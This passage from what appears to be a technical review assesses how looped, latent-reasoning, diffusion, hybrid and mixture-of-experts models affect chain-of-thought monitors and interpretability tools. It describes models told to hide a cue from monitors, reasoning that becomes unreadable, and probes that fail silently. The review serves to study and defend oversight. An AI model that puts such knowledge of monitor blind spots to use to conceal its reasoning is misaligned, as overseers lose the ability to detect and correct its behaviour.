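| Engineering | 54 | 48 | 44 | 47 | 51 | 43 |
| Health | 39 | 55 | 59 | 39 | 38 | 33 |
| Safety | 10 | 8 | 9 | 20 | 15 | 20 |
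| Law (condition) | 93 | 95 | 95 | 93 | 92 | 90 |
| Knowledge (condition) | 92 | 93 | 89 | 94 | 96 | 92 |
| Preference (condition) | 99 | 100 | 99 | 96 | 97 | 97 |

In the 1.4B model, doubling the number of loops cut the score from 77.9% to 41.8% on logic, from 40.8% to 23.6% on science and from 54.4% to 43.6% on engineering. Scores on most of the other tasks changed little, but the health score rose by 20 points. In the 2.6B model, scores on the same three tasks were higher at six loops than at four before they fell, and they fell by less than in the 1.4B model.

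Some of these differences may be chance. The logic task has only 50 questions with four attempts at each, so even if every question counted, a difference of up to about ten points could easily be noise. The smaller model's 36-point drop is far larger than that. The engineering task has 100 questions, so a difference of up to about seven points could be noise, including the larger model's four-point drop.

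Without the instruction to hide the cue, the science scores still fell from 49.5% to 32.8% in the smaller model and from 66.2% to 50.0% in the larger one, so the instruction doesn't fully explain the drop. But the average over all eight tasks hardly changed, going from 71.0% to 68.8% in the smaller model and from 72.2% to 71.9% in the larger one.

Wang and colleagues checked whether worse task performance or shorter outputs explained the changes in monitorability. They found no significant correlation between changes in monitorability and changes in success rate or length across the 32 combinations of task, model and stress test. The transcripts suggest that the models changed how they wrote about the cue. In one logic puzzle, the model at four loops mentioned the user's guess in 22 passages of its chain of thought and openly treated the guess as its target. At six loops, it mentioned the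 guess in six passages and used it to check its own work. At eight loops, it gave the same solution without mentioning the guess. Wang and colleagues do not claim to know the mechanism.

Even at eight loops, the reasoning text remained the most useful thing to monitor. When the smaller model was instructed to hide the cue on the logic task, a monitor that saw only its final answers scored 4.5%, compared with 41.8% for one that read only the reasoning and 59.7% for one that read both. Adding loops can also lower the scores of answer-only monitors more than those of monitors that read the reasoning. On the law task, with no instruction to hide the cue, the smaller model's answer-only score fell from 93.5% at four loops to 31.8% at eight, while its reasoning score stayed above 99%. The larger model showed no such drop.

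Ouro is a weak test of the main worry about looping, that it permits long unwritten reasoning. Without the cue, doubling the loops raised average success rates only from 27.0% to 28.1% in the smaller model and from 34.7% to 36.7% in the larger one. The declines in monitorability therefore show that extra loops can change what a model writes about its reasons, but not what happens when extra loops let a model solve much harder problems without writing out its reasoning. A developer who wanted eight loops would also probably train the model with eight from the start, and that model might use them differently from one whose default is four.

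### Looped models against ordinary ones

Most looped models have a fixed number of loops, so researchers can test the effect of looping only by comparing them with other models. Wang and colleagues compared Nanbeige4.2-3B, which runs its 22 layers twice, with six ordinary models: two with a similar number of parameters, two with about 22 layers, and two with about 44 layers, the number Nanbeige has after looping.

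Nanbeige was at least as easy to monitor as most of the six ordinary models. Without a stress test, it averaged 81.4%, while they averaged between 66.1% and 76.9%. When told not to mention the cue, it averaged 78.8%, and only one of the six scored higher, at 79.3%.

This is evidence that looping does not generally make models much harder to monitor, but these models also differ in training data, post-training, type of attention and ability. A looped model with unusually open post-training could outscore an ordinary one even if looping made it somewhat harder to monitor. There may also be contrary evidence in a September 2026 post by Nick Kuhn and others, which Wang and colleagues cite. Its title reports that, in one setting, deep recurrent models are less robustly monitorable than normal ones.

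The shortage of capable looped models limits both comparisons. Wang and colleagues also tried Huginn-0125, a looped base model with 3.5 billion parameters, but it rarely made meaningful use of the cue and did not reliably follow the stress-test instructions. They left out MonitorBench's agent and coding tasks, where a developer would most want a monitor, because these were too hard for current open looped models. The results therefore don't show whether a frontier model would stay monitorable after the same change. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, but several things changed at once between the two models.

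### Latent reasoning and what can replace the text

A model that reasons in vectors produces no reasoning text, so the monitor has to read something else. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, compared several substitutes for that text on versions of Llama-3.2-1B, a Meta model with about a billion parameters. One version wrote out its reasoning, another gave only the answer, and two reasoned in vectors.

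The two latent designs, CODI and SIM-CoT, both learn from a model that writes out its reasoning steps. CODI learns to reach the same answers using a few vectors instead of written steps, and to match the writing model's internal state just before the answer. SIM-CoT adds a decoder, a second network that learns to turn each vector back into the corresponding written step, so its vectors should be easier to translate.

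One of the maths problems asks how long it takes to write three books of 400 pages at 20 pages a day. The version with written reasoning outputs 3 × 400 = 1200, then 1200 / 20 = 60, then the answer, while the latent versions output only the answer.

The hint was again a user's guess, and it was always correct. Ferreira and colleagues counted the model as relying on the hint if it gave the hinted answer with the hint and a different answer without it. A wrong hint would have made the monitor's task trivial. A model rarely reaches a particular wrong answer on its own, so the monitor could have detected reliance just by comparing the answer with the hint.

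At first, the latent models didn't follow the hints in maths. CODI's accuracy even fell from 55.5% to 30.7% when the prompt contained the right answer. Ferreira and colleagues therefore fine-tuned every version to use hints and saved copies at different levels of reliance on them. This made the comparison fairer, but it also taught the models the behaviour that the monitors had to detect.

They compared the following monitors by AUC:

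- a simple rule that flags every answer matching the hint
- an off-the-shelf language model, Qwen3-14B, reading the written reasoning
- a language model fine-tuned on labelled examples, reading whatever text was available, including vectors translated into words by the logit lens or SIM-CoT's decoder
- a probe reading the model's activations at the answer

The probe did best for most combinations of task and model. On maths, monitors reading the written reasoning could match it, because that reasoning often contradicted the answer. For example, a model might mistakenly divide by 40, get 30, and then give the hinted answer of 60. The answer contradicted the last calculated step in 79% of cases where the model relied on the hint, but in only 4% of the others.

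On commonsense questions, written reasoning gave monitors no such advantage. Many different arguments can support the same answer, so the model could write a plausible justification for the hinted one. The chosen answer was missing from the reasoning in only 26% of the cases where the model relied on the hint, against 7% of the rest. To test this explanation, Ferreira and colleagues replaced the reasoning in the cases of reliance with reasoning from other, randomly chosen questions, so that it no longer matched the answer. The fine-tuned monitor's AUC rose from 0.68 to 0.82. Whether a monitor could use the text thus depended on how closely the task tied the reasoning to the answer.

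Translating the vectors worked in maths but not on the commonsense questions. In maths, the logit lens often turned the vectors into numbers from the calculation, and a monitor fine-tuned on this output did about as well as one reading the written steps. On the commonsense questions, the logit lens produced mostly short, unreadable fragments. SIM-CoT's training was meant to make the vectors translatable, but its decoder did not improve the monitor on either task. On the commonsense questions, the decoder produced the same uninformative phrase about "People" for every vector.

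From these results, Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the task and the access to a model's internals matter more than whether it reasons in text or in vectors. That fits their tests on familiar kinds of question, but it fits less well with their tests on new datasets, for which they did not retrain the monitors. The table shows the probes' results, with the change from the original dataset in brackets.

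| Model version | AUC on new maths problems | AUC on new commonsense questions |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 0.90 (−0.01) | 0.88 (−0.06) |
| Written reasoning | 0.91 (0.00) | 0.76 (−0.05) |
| CODI | 0.87 (−0.03) | 0.74 (−0.17) |
| SIM-CoT | 0.85 (−0.05) | 0.53 (−0.25) |

On the new commonsense questions, the probes for latent models lost three to five times as much AUC as the probe for the model with written reasoning. SIM-CoT's probe fell close to chance, below the simple rule's 0.63. This failure is silent, so a developer who replaces a text monitor with a probe after a change to latent reasoning has to validate the probe on several kinds of task.

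A probe also needs labelled examples of the behaviour it is meant to detect. Ferreira and colleagues could make these labels by running each question with and without the hint, but nobody can make labels for misbehaviour they haven't thought of. The off-the-shelf language model needed no examples and reached 0.87 on the new maths problems by reading the written steps. A monitor that reads ordinary text may also detect problems it wasn't asked to look for, which a probe for reliance on hints can't do.

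The latent models, which have a billion parameters and handle short problems, are also a weak stand-in for a large model that does its serious reasoning in vectors. Ferreira and colleagues note that in earlier studies, removing the latent vectors did not reduce accuracy on question answering. If that holds here, the monitors were looking for reasoning in vectors the model didn't need. The substitutes may soon matter for much larger models, though. According to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*, OpenAI is investigating activation monitoring as an alternative to relying only on visible reasoning.

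### A perfect probe that detects only the prompt

Probes on a looped model can also reach a high AUC because of the prompt alone. Fatima tested this in *When Depth Adds Nothing* on a looped model with 2.3 million parameters. Fatima used reinforcement learning to fine-tune the model on a task with a leak, a part of the input that revealed how to earn the reward, and then trained a linear probe at every loop.

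Every probe reached a perfect AUC of 1.0, but the probes could have done so by recognising the leak in the input. Probes on the model before reinforcement learning also scored 1.0, as did probes on the input embedding, the vectors that enter the model before any layer has run. A single bit recording whether the input contained the leak scored 0.99. The loops therefore added no information for the monitor, and the result doesn't show that developers can monitor a looped model by reading its activations after each loop. Fatima recommends that every study that probes a looped model include a comparison with the input layer.

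Ferreira and colleagues avoid the simplest form of this problem because every prompt in their monitoring test contains a hint, so a probe can't do well just by detecting one. But it could still do well by detecting difficult questions. The most heavily fine-tuned models gave the hinted answer more than 90% of the time, so whether they "relied on the hint" depended almost entirely on whether they would have got the question wrong without it. The answer-only model had the best probe on the new commonsense questions, which is at least consistent with this explanation. A probe given only the question would show how much of the AUC comes from difficulty.

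### Text diffusion

DiffusionGemma, a text diffusion model from Google, is much larger than the looped and latent-reasoning models above. It adapts Gemma 4 26B A4B, an ordinary model with 26 billion parameters, about 4 billion of them active for each token. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, compares the two models.

DiffusionGemma writes blocks of 256 tokens. Each block begins as random tokens, and the model revises it over up to 48 rounds, though it usually stops after 12 to 16. In each round, the network reads the whole block in both directions and predicts every token again. It keeps the high-confidence predictions and replaces the rest with new random tokens. For each position, it also passes the next round a vector that mixes the possible tokens, weighted by their predicted probabilities. When the block is finished,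 the model adds it to the prompt and starts another.

The model's opaque serial depth depends on whether one counts these vectors as readable. The ordinary Gemma 4 has a depth of 21,235. A 48-round run has a depth of 608,016 (28.6 times as much) if the vectors count as unreadable, and 23,571 (1.1 times as much) if they count as readable.

Engels and colleagues tested whether the model needs the unreadable part of the vectors. They flattened the contribution of every token with a probability below 3%, so that only the likely tokens could carry information from one round to the next. Performance on coding, maths and science benchmarks stayed the same. They then looked at the likely tokens in responses to 800 prompts from real users. Even in the first round, more than 85% of these tokens matched, or had a similar meaning to, a token within ten positions in the final text. Most of the information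 passing between rounds therefore seems to consist of guesses about the final text.

For this model, the result supports Brown-Cohen and colleagues' decision to count token mixtures as readable, which Sheffield and colleagues reject. It isn't conclusive, because the vectors still carried the likely tokens' exact probabilities as well as the tokens themselves. Engels and colleagues also warn that the model's transparency may come from how Google trained it, and that heavy reinforcement learning could make such vectors more opaque.

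They then ran the published part of OpenAI's suite on both models and found them similarly monitorable, even though DiffusionGemma's chains of thought were shorter, which usually makes monitoring harder. The comparison left out five of the intervention datasets because at least one of the models hardly responded to the cue. It also included no outcome-property evaluation, because DiffusionGemma never misbehaved on the only published one. The comparison therefore doesn't show how well a monitor would catch DiffusionGemma cheating.

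It also does not test what happens inside a single block. The reasoning in these evaluations ran across many blocks, and from one block to the next DiffusionGemma works much like an ordinary model, building on finished text. Within a block, it can use steps that later disappear. In one example, Engels and colleagues asked it to continue a number sequence but to write "Gold" in place of a final digit 3. The model first wrote the 3, used it to calculate the following terms, and then replaced it with "Gold". A monitor reading only the finished text would not see the digit used to calculate the later terms.

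A monitor could read the drafts too, but its prompts would be much longer and more expensive. Larger blocks would allow more complex reasoning within a single block. Engels and colleagues therefore propose new evaluations in which all the model's reasoning fits into fewer than 256 tokens.

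## Retesting interpretability tools when attention is replaced

A monitor that checks a model's text output can run on any design that produces text. Probes, steering vectors, sparse autoencoders and circuit analysis work on the model's layers, and researchers developed most of them on transformers with softmax attention. Many recent models, such as Qwen3.5 and Granite 4.0-H, keep softmax attention in only a few layers. The other layers summarise the earlier text in a state of fixed size, which saves memory and computation on long texts but removes the record of which earlier tokens each token draws on.

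### What softmax attention lets an analyst see

Two formulas summarise how a softmax attention head reads the text:

weight(t, i) = exp(q_t · k_i / √d) / Σ_j exp(q_t · k_j / √d)

output(t) = Σ_i weight(t, i) v_i

Here q, k and v are the queries, keys and values, d is the number of entries in a key, and the sums run up to token t. The weights form a matrix with a row for each token that reads and a column for each token it reads from. An analyst can look up any connection in this matrix, or set one weight to zero without changing the others.

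According to the survey *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), research on how transformers work has concentrated on individual attention heads and how they combine. The best-known finding is the induction circuit, in which two heads complete a repeated pattern. If "Ada Lovelace" appears in a text and "Ada" appears again later, the circuit raises the score of "Lovelace" as the next word.

The attention matrix shows where a head reads, but *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) notes that the weights do not always reflect which inputs matter to the output. Analysts therefore test circuit claims by patching. They record an activation on one prompt, insert it into the model's run on another prompt, and check whether the answer changes.

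### Variants that keep the matrix

Some changes to attention save memory but keep the attention matrix. In grouped-query attention, several query heads share one set of keys and values. Llama-3.1-8B has four query heads per set. Each head still has its own queries and attention matrix, so an analyst can patch one head's query alone, but patching a key or value affects all four heads that share it.

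In sliding-window attention, each token can attend only to the most recent tokens. With a window of 1,024 tokens, information from 5,000 tokens back has to pass through at least five such layers, unless the model also has layers with full attention. A circuit that needed one attention layer in the old model may therefore need five in the new one. In sparse attention, a selection step chooses which earlier tokens each token can attend to. Patching an activation may change this selection as well as the attention weights, so the analyst has to record both.

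Circuit analysis methods still apply to all these variants, but the analyst has to find the heads and connections again. Probes, steering vectors and lenses operate on the residual stream, which keeps the same form, so they only need refitting.

### Variants that replace the matrix with a state

Linear attention drops the softmax, so the output becomes Σ_i (q_t · k_i) v_i. The query now appears only as a common factor, and the layer no longer has to store each key and value separately. It can add them all into one matrix S:

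S_t = S_(t−1) + k_t v_tᵀ

output(t) = S_tᵀ q_t

The term k_t v_tᵀ is a table of every entry of the key multiplied by every entry of the value. If the key and value have 128 entries each, S holds 16,384 numbers, however long the text is. A softmax head with keys and values of the same size stores 25.6 million numbers after 100,000 tokens.

The drawback is that stored pairs overlap. Suppose S holds two pairs whose keys have length one and a dot product of 0.1. Reading S with the first key returns v₁ + 0.1 v₂, a mixture of the two values. At most 128 keys of this dimension can all be perpendicular to each other, so some overlap is unavoidable in a longer text. An analyst who looks only at S cannot tell what each token contributed.

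Gated DeltaNet, the design in Qwen3.5, also erases:

S_t = α_t (I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ) S_(t−1) + β_t k_t v_tᵀ

The forget gate α_t shrinks everything in the state. The term with k_t k_tᵀ removes what the state holds under the current key, and β_t sets how strongly the update erases the old value and writes the new one. Suppose a text gives mango=wood and later mango=steel, and both mentions produce the same unit-length key. With α and β equal to 1, only "steel" remains under that key, whereas plain linear attention would return the sum of the two values.

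Mamba, a state-space model, updates a state h from each input x:

h_t = A_t h_(t−1) + B_t x_t

y_t = C_t h_t

The layer computes A, B and C from the current input, so how much it keeps depends on the text. Substituting the first equation into itself gives the influence of token i on a later token t as C_t A_t A_(t−1) … A_(i+1) B_i. Calculating this for every pair of tokens gives something like an attention matrix. However, its entries need not be positive or add up to one, and it leaves out the convolution through which Mamba layers also move information between tokens.

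### Tools that read the residual stream

*Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024) reports the first systematic test of transformer interpretability tools on models without softmax attention. It covers Mamba and RWKV, a recurrent design with a form of linear attention. Both models have a residual stream.

The steering experiments compared Mamba 2.8B with BTLM-3B, a transformer pretrained on the same dataset, and RWKV-v5 7B with Llama-2-7B-chat. They used steering vectors for seven behaviours, including hallucination, sycophancy and refusal. The largest change in the probability of a behaviour was about 0.15 in Mamba and 0.20 in BTLM. Sycophancy and refusal hardly changed in either Mamba or BTLM, and they changed less in RWKV than in Llama 2. However, RWKV responded more consistently than Llama 2 across layers and steering strengths.

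Recurrent models can also be steered through their state. Paulo and colleagues averaged the difference in the state, as well as in the residual stream, and added the state average to the state. In RWKV, adding a "use French" vector once, just before the reply, was enough to produce a story in French. Steering both the state and the stream had slightly more effect than steering one, but less than the sum of their separate effects, perhaps because changing the stream already alters the state.

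The tuned lens worked on three sizes of Mamba and on RWKV-v4 3B. It predicted the output better than the logit lens at every layer, and it improved with depth. The logit lens did badly in Mamba's early layers, where it mostly returned the input token. Paulo and colleagues attribute this to Mamba using the same matrix for embedding and unembedding. If they are right, the problem does not come from replacing attention, and a transformer that shares the matrix could have it too.

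The test closest to a safety application used eleven versions each of Mamba and BTLM. Researchers had trained each version on one kind of question, to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and wrongly when it contained Bob. Paulo and colleagues fitted probes on easy questions with Alice and tested whether they could find the right answer to hard questions with Bob. Logistic-regression probes averaged an AUC of 0.76 on Mamba and 0.69 on BTLM, and a simpler method based on differences in averages reached 0.78 and 0.75. Scores depended far more on the type of question than on the architecture. In both models, both methods scored at least 0.96 on sentiment but stayed close to chance on modular addition and squaring.

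A related detector, meant to flag Bob's questions as anomalous from the pattern of probe scores across layers, did slightly worse on Mamba. Its average AUC was 0.76 to 0.82, depending on the probing method, compared with 0.81 to 0.85 on BTLM. The drop was much larger on natural-language inference (judging whether one sentence follows from another), where the logistic-regression version scored 1.00 on BTLM and 0.60 on Mamba.

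Paulo and colleagues fitted every vector, lens and probe anew on each model. Their results therefore support the methods but do not show that a tool fitted to a transformer would work on its recurrent successor. The study also left out hybrid models and circuit analysis.

### Attribution and sparse autoencoders

Attribution methods give each input word a share of the credit for an output. Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the output score back through the network, and the total credit must stay the same from layer to layer. *MambaLRP* (Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues, 2024) found that a basic version, which multiplies each input by its gradient, breaks this rule in three parts of a Mamba layer.

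The simplest case is a gate that multiplies two signals. If both signals equal the input, and the input is 3, the output is 9 and the gradient is 6. Multiplying the gradient by the input gives 18 units of credit for an output of 9. MambaLRP treats half of the output as a constant, so the gradient is 3 and the credit is 9. In the state-space part, A, B and C also depend on the input, and MambaLRP holds them constant in the backward pass. It makes a similar correction to the activation function.

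Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested each explanation by blanking out words in order of the credit it gave them, once from most to least and once from least to most, and measuring the area between the two curves of the model's score. A larger area means a better ranking. On a set of medical biographies with Mamba-2.8B, MambaLRP scored 7.08, and the better of two methods based on Mamba's implied attention matrix scored 5.33. Random credit scored −0.04, and the basic gradient method scored −1.43. The gradient method failed silently, because it ran normally but ranked the words worse than chance.

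Sparse autoencoders also need a new design to cover the recurrent state. An ordinary one can still approximate a recurrent model's residual stream, but its features are vectors, while a Gated DeltaNet layer writes matrices to its state. *WriteSAE* (Young, 2026) gives each feature the same form as those writes, a product of two vectors. Young replaced single writes in Qwen3.5-0.8B with the most active feature. At 92.4% of 4,851 positions, this changed the model's predictions less than deleting the write did.

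Beating deletion is a fairly weak test, and replacement did no better than chance when the same training recipe was used on Qwen3.5-4B, a larger model in the same family. Fewer than 1% of features matched closely across different random seeds.

Patching works on recurrent models if the analyst patches states instead of heads. *Towards Universality* (2024) used it to find an induction circuit in Mamba. Patching the state had the largest effect in layer 17, a weaker effect in layer 20, and almost none in most other layers. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) used ordinary activation patching to find where the model recalls facts, but treated patching attention connections as a separate challenge.

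### Retesting one circuit claim on a hybrid

Suppose analysts have validated the claim that certain attention heads in a transformer look up values listed in the prompt. When a prompt lists pairs such as mango=wood and asks for the value of mango, these heads find the matching entry and copy its value into the answer. The developer then switches to a hybrid model, which keeps softmax attention in only some layers. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (Zeng, Feng and Chen, 2026) reports most of the experiments that a retest would need. Its main model, Qwen3.5-9B, has 32 layers in eight groups, each with three Gated DeltaNet layers followed by one softmax attention layer.

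The old procedure would look for the heads responsible for retrieval. Zeng and colleagues cut the model off after each layer in turn, and its retrieval of values did not exceed chance until they kept layer 19, a softmax layer, when it jumped to 67% of the full model's level. In the full model, the head they tracked in layer 19 put 83% of its attention on the right entry. An analyst who stopped here would confirm the old claim without asking how layer 19 got its query.

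The retest has to patch the linear-attention layers too:

1. **Remove each block of linear attention.** Without the block just before layer 19 (layers 16–18), the model still answered every question correctly. But layer 19's attention to the right entry fell from 83% to 6%, and the right value's lead over an alternative fell from 23.8 to 11.6. Accuracy did not change because later softmax layers found the entry, and a lead of 11.6 still makes the right value about 100,000 times as likely as the alternative.
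2. **Transplant each block's output.** Zeng and colleagues ran two prompts with the same list, one asking about banana and the other about ginger. They copied a block's output at the last token from the first run into the second. For layers 16–18, the model then gave banana's value in 99% of cases. For every other block, it never did.
3. **Separate the query from the keys.** They recomputed layer 19's attention with a query from a run without the block and normal keys, then with a normal query and keys from the run without it. Its preference for the right entry fell from 5.45 to 1.36 in the first case and only to 4.80 in the second.
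4. **Transplant the state.** Copying the block's recurrent states just before the last token redirected 99% of answers. Copying the block's input at the last token redirected none.

The old account of the circuit is incomplete. Transplanting only the linear-attention blocks made layer 19 look up a different entry, so the circuit has to include layers 16–18, which build the query. Monitoring only layer 19 is also risky, because the removal test showed that the model can answer correctly while that layer barely attends to the right entry.

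The result depends on how many layers are patched together. Transplanting any one of the three layers in the block changed no answers, so an analyst working layer by layer would have missed the effect. In Granite 4.0-7B, two softmax layers do the lookup. Transplanting only the block before the first changed at most 6% of answers, while transplanting the blocks before both layers together changed 90% to 100%. In Qwen3.5-27B, no single block was enough, but transplanting five together redirected 98% of answers.

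Zeng and colleagues' paired prompts had the same entries in the same order, so the transplant could have carried either the name of the key or its position in the list. Kale, Baser and Vishwanath (2026) separated these possibilities in *The Key Handoff*. In a simplified version of their test, one prompt says that a ball belongs to Alice and that Alice is in the office, with Alice's entry on row 14. The other prompt puts Alice in the garden and Bob in the kitchen, with Bob's entry on row 14. The analyst transplants the state from the first prompt into the second. If the model then favours "office", the state carried the finished answer. "Garden" would mean that it carried Alice's name, and "kitchen" that it carried the row.

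In three hybrids, when the name and row disagreed, the place matching the name ranked first among seven candidates in 28% to 39% of cases, compared with 14% by chance. Both the name and the row had an influence, but the name had more. Kale and colleagues also found that a probe could still read the name after the main attention layer had used it, even in hybrids where transplanting the name no longer had any effect. A probe can therefore find information that the rest of the model no longer uses.

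The retest also has to cover the recurrent layers after the last attention layer. Kale and colleagues found that in four of seven hybrids, writing a different fact into the memory of these layers raised the odds of the model answering with that fact by a factor of 1.3 to 2.7. Neither architecture nor training determined which hybrids showed this effect, so an analyst cannot rule it out for a new hybrid just because an older model with a similar design didn't show it.

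Some designs seem to build queries in similar ways. Zeng and colleagues replaced the query-building block in Granite 4.0-1B, which uses Mamba-2, with one from Qwen3.5-0.8B. They fitted linear maps to translate between the two models without changing the weights. Accuracy was 92%, compared with 1% when they removed the block. Transfer in the opposite direction between larger models, from Granite 4.0-7B to Qwen3.5-9B, worked less well, with 46% accuracy compared with 75% for the intact model on the same test.

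### When attention starts reading in both directions

Converting a model to masked diffusion keeps softmax attention but lets it read later tokens too, so the model can fill in blanks using the text on both sides. Kong, Lee and Jo (2026), in *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models*, compared Dream-7B and DiffuLLaMA-7B with the autoregressive models whose weights they started from, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-2-7B respectively.

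For each task, they estimated how much each connection between components affected the answer and kept the top 1,000 in each model. The table shows roughly how many of these connections the two models shared, calculated from the published overlap scores. It also shows the average layer of the important components before and after conversion.

| Task | Shared, Qwen pair | Shared, Llama pair | Average layer, Qwen pair | Average layer, Llama pair |
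|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the recipient in a short story | 324 | 162 | 17.5 → 20.4 | 18.2 → 19.8 |
| Give a later year | 450 | 102 | 18.7 → 14.4 | 17.3 → 11.7 |
| Reach a target number by arithmetic | 16 | 62 | 16.5 → 4.8 | 17.1 → 5.3 |
| Fill in a missing phrase | 367 | 35 | 13.7 → 3.8 | 13.1 → 3.9 |

The name circuit was preserved best and stayed in the later layers. Removing the shared connections cut accuracy to 28.1%, while removing the same number of random unshared connections left it at 92.4%. The year circuit moved to somewhat earlier layers. On the arithmetic and missing-phrase tasks, which depend on the whole sequence, the important components moved to the first few layers.

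The change in depth separates the tasks more clearly than the number of shared connections does. The Qwen pair shared more connections on the missing-phrase task than on the name task, even though the components moved ten layers. Kong and colleagues analysed only questions that both models in a pair got right, which was about 20% of the arithmetic problems. The training data changed along with the objective, so the results describe the whole conversion, not two-way attention alone. Even for the name task, most of the top connections changed after conversion, so an analyst could not reuse the old list.

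### What to refit and what to redesign

| Tool | Shared keys, sliding windows or sparse attention | Linear attention, state-space layers or hybrids |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Refit | Refit, and check each type of question separately |
| Steering vector | Refit | Refit, and check sycophancy and refusal in particular |
| Tuned lens | Refit | Refit |
| Sparse autoencoder | Retrain | Retrain for the residual stream, redesign for the state |
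| Circuit analysis | Find the heads and connections again | Redesign to patch blocks and states as well as heads |
| Gradient-based attribution | Repeat the word-removal test | Redesign the rules for gates and states, then test |

The advice to refit is based mostly on evidence from models with at most 7 billion parameters and no softmax attention. The evidence on hybrids mainly concerns retrieving facts from a prompt, not deception or harmful intent. A developer who moves to a hybrid therefore still has to validate the refitted probes on the property they are meant to detect.

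Developers can also make a hybrid by distilling an existing transformer, converting most of its attention layers. If the residual stream keeps its width, the old probes and steering vectors will still run on the hybrid but can fail without raising an error, so the developer should score them on labelled examples from the hybrid before using them.

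## Retesting interpretability tools when layers are split into experts

A developer can also change the feed-forward blocks and leave attention alone. In a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, each block contains many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. This adds parameters without adding much computation per token. *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* (Ye, Yuan and Sharkey, 2026) notes that the ten highest-ranked models with published architectures on the website Artificial Analysis all used this design.

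### How a router chooses experts

The router multiplies the token's vector h by a matrix W to get one score per expert. It keeps the k highest scores, converts them into weights with a softmax, and adds up the chosen experts' outputs in proportion to their weights:

r = W h

g_j = exp(r_j) / Σ_i exp(r_i), with the sum over the k chosen experts (g_j = 0 for the others)

output = Σ_j g_j E_j(h)

Here r_j is the score of expert j, g_j is its weight, and E_j(h) is its output. Some models also have a shared expert that processes every token.

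Suppose a layer has four experts, A to D, with scores of 2.0, 1.0, 0.9 and −1.0. The router picks the top two, A and B, with weights of 0.73 and 0.27. If A's output along some direction is 4 and B's is 10, the layer adds 0.73 × 4 + 0.27 × 10 = 5.6 to the residual stream in that direction. A slightly different input raises C's score to 1.1, so the router picks A and C, with weights of 0.71 and 0.29. If C's output is −10, the layer adds almost nothing in that direction. In an ordinary (dense) model, the output of a feed-forward block changes smoothly with its input, so it has no such jumps.

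Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model used in several of the studies below, has 48 layers of 128 experts each. Every token uses eight experts per layer, so each layer has about 1.4 trillion possible combinations. A circuit that analysts validated on one set of prompts may therefore be absent on prompts that the router sends to other experts. Several experts may also compute the same feature, so removing it from one expert may not remove it from the model.

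### Tools that read the residual stream

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) layer adds its output to the residual stream just as a dense block does, so developers can fit probes, lenses, steering vectors and residual-stream autoencoders in the usual way. Ye and colleagues used probes on six MoE models with 7 to 106 billion parameters to find where the stream holds a token's language, identity and position. These properties are much simpler than deception or harmful intent.

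In MoE models, adding a steering vector to the residual stream may also change which experts the router picks. A router responds only to certain directions in the stream. In Google's Gemma 4 26B-A4B, for example, the stream has 2,816 numbers per token and each router scores 128 experts, so a router can respond to at most 128 independent directions. *What MoE Routing Controls* (Athmaram, Rao and Ma, 2026) cites a method that restricts steering to directions the router can't respond to.

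But a vector that doesn't affect one layer's router may still affect later ones. Ye and colleagues split the stream at each layer into the part that could affect that layer's router and the part that could not. The second part predicted the next layer's top expert with 65–75% accuracy, compared with about 35% for the first. A developer who validates a steering vector on an MoE model should therefore also record which experts the model uses with and without the vector.

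### Whether experts have readable roles

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) argue in *The Expert Strikes Back* that experts in an MoE model come close to each having one job that people can name, which would give circuit analysis a ready-made list of parts. They compared 12 models on 58 concepts, such as parts of speech and elements of LaTeX and code, using probes that could read only a few neurons inside a feed-forward block or expert. If a single neuron is enough to detect a concept, the model has not spread that concept over many neurons.

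The best single neurons in MoE models often detected a concept almost perfectly, while those in dense models did much worse. OLMoE, which uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters per token, beat the dense OLMo-7B, so total parameter count doesn't explain the advantage. Models that use a smaller share of their experts also did better. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses a sixteenth of its experts, scored higher than Mixtral, which uses a quarter.

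The comparison favours MoE models somewhat. Herbst and colleagues report the best result from any layer and any expert, and an MoE layer can have dozens of experts to search, while a dense layer has one block. They also tested each expert's neurons only on the tokens the router sent to that expert. A neuron can do well on this test and still miss the same concept in tokens sent to other experts, which would be a serious flaw in a monitor.

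Herbst and colleagues then had a language model label whole experts, based on the passages where each expert changed the residual stream most. A second model used the labels to predict which new passages activated the expert. Most labels had an F1 score above 0.8, where 1 is perfect and both missed cases and false alarms lower the score. The labels described narrow roles, such as closing brackets in LaTeX or naming Iranian provinces and counties. On prompts written to match an expert's label, the expert was usually among the eight largest contributors to the expected word. However, OLMoE runs only eight experts per layer, so this mostly shows that the router had selected the expert.

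Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE Interprets MoE*, reach a similar conclusion by a different method. They trained sparse autoencoders on the summed output of three layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B. Because that output is a weighted sum, the activation of any active feature splits exactly into one contribution per expert, plus an offset:

activation of feature i = b_i + Σ_j g_j (w_i · E_j(h))

where w_i is the row of the autoencoder's weights that detects feature i. In layer 30, the largest contributor supplied 51% of a feature's activation on average, although the largest router weight averaged only 23%. Zhuo and colleagues say that an expert dominates a feature if it accounts for at least a fifth of the contributions across their text. By this fairly low standard, 57% to 62% of features had exactly one dominant expert, and another 23% to 36% had two. An analyst who traces a dangerous feature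 to one expert should therefore check for a second.

The dominated features gave many experts a recognisable subject. For one expert in layer 30, 87% of the sampled features concerned Java programming, compared with 2% of those from the other experts. Other experts specialised in front-end web code or geometry, but expert 72 combined algorithms with exercise and health.

Other researchers regard it as normal for one expert to handle unrelated topics. *RouterInterp* (2026) proposes that each expert serves many scattered, very narrow topics. Ye and colleagues argue that single experts respond to unrelated concepts, and that only the sequence of experts a token passes through has a consistent meaning. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, colons took visibly different paths depending on whether they appeared in Python type annotations, before lists or in clock times. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*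 (2026) is more sceptical and concludes that we should not expect routing to match human categories unless training explicitly aims for that.

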